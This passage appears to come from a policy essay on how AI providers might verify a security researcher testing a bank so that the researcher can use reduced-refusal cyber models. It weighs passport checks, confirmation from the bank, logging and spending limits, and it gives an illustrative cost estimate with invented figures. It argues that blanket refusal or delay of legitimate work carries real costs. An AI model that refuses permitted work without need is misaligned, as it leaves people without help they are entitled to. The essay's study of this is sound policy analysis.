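Under OpenAI's current rules, the researcher would probably fail to get Daybreak Red. They would have to apply as a company, and the business check may have no record to compare the certificate with. Even if the company passed, Daybreak's ordinary terms appear to exclude work for outside clients, which this job is. The researcher might still get Daybreak Blue as an individual and use the weaker GPT-6 Sol.

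A provider could do better by combining several of the designs. The researcher would get access with standard safeguards on the first day, enough to review the bank's code and write fixes. The passport would confirm who they are. A tax receipt could support the paper certificate, but whether the company legally exists matters less, because a registered company can attack a bank just as well as an unregistered one. The provider mainly needs to know who holds the account and whether the bank agreed to the test.

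The bank can answer the second question. A country without a company register may still publish a list of licensed banks, and the provider could get the bank's phone number from that list instead of from the researcher. The provider would ask the bank which machines the test covers and when the test ends. The bank's confirmation is better than a university's endorsement because the bank has the most to lose if the researcher is dishonest. The check could still fail if the person who answers the phone is the researcher's accomplice.

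If the bank confirms the job, the provider could allow reduced refusals for those machines for four weeks, keep the logs, and set a spending limit that fits the work. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that in the second example the passport and the phone call lower p from 0.01 to 0.001, and the logs and the restriction to the bank's machines lower m from 0.8 to 0.2. With e still at 0.2, the harm needed to justify refusal rises from about $0.77 million to about $31 million. These inputs are invented too, and m would fall less if the researcher could disguise somebody else's server as the bank's.

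The arrangement works less well if the researcher has no client and is looking for flaws in free software that hospitals use. No owner can give permission in the same way, although the software's maintainers could confirm that the researcher has reported real flaws before. If nobody can vouch for the researcher, the provider could run the scan itself, as Anthropic does with Mythos for some customers.

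The provider might also fail to reach the bank. After two weeks, say, it should give the researcher that reason, let them suggest another contact at the bank, and leave their ordinary access unchanged. Making the researcher wait would protect the bank only temporarily. If open models keep trailing frontier models by four to seven months, the researcher could download an equally capable one by the middle of next year, and no provider would have logs of what they did with it.
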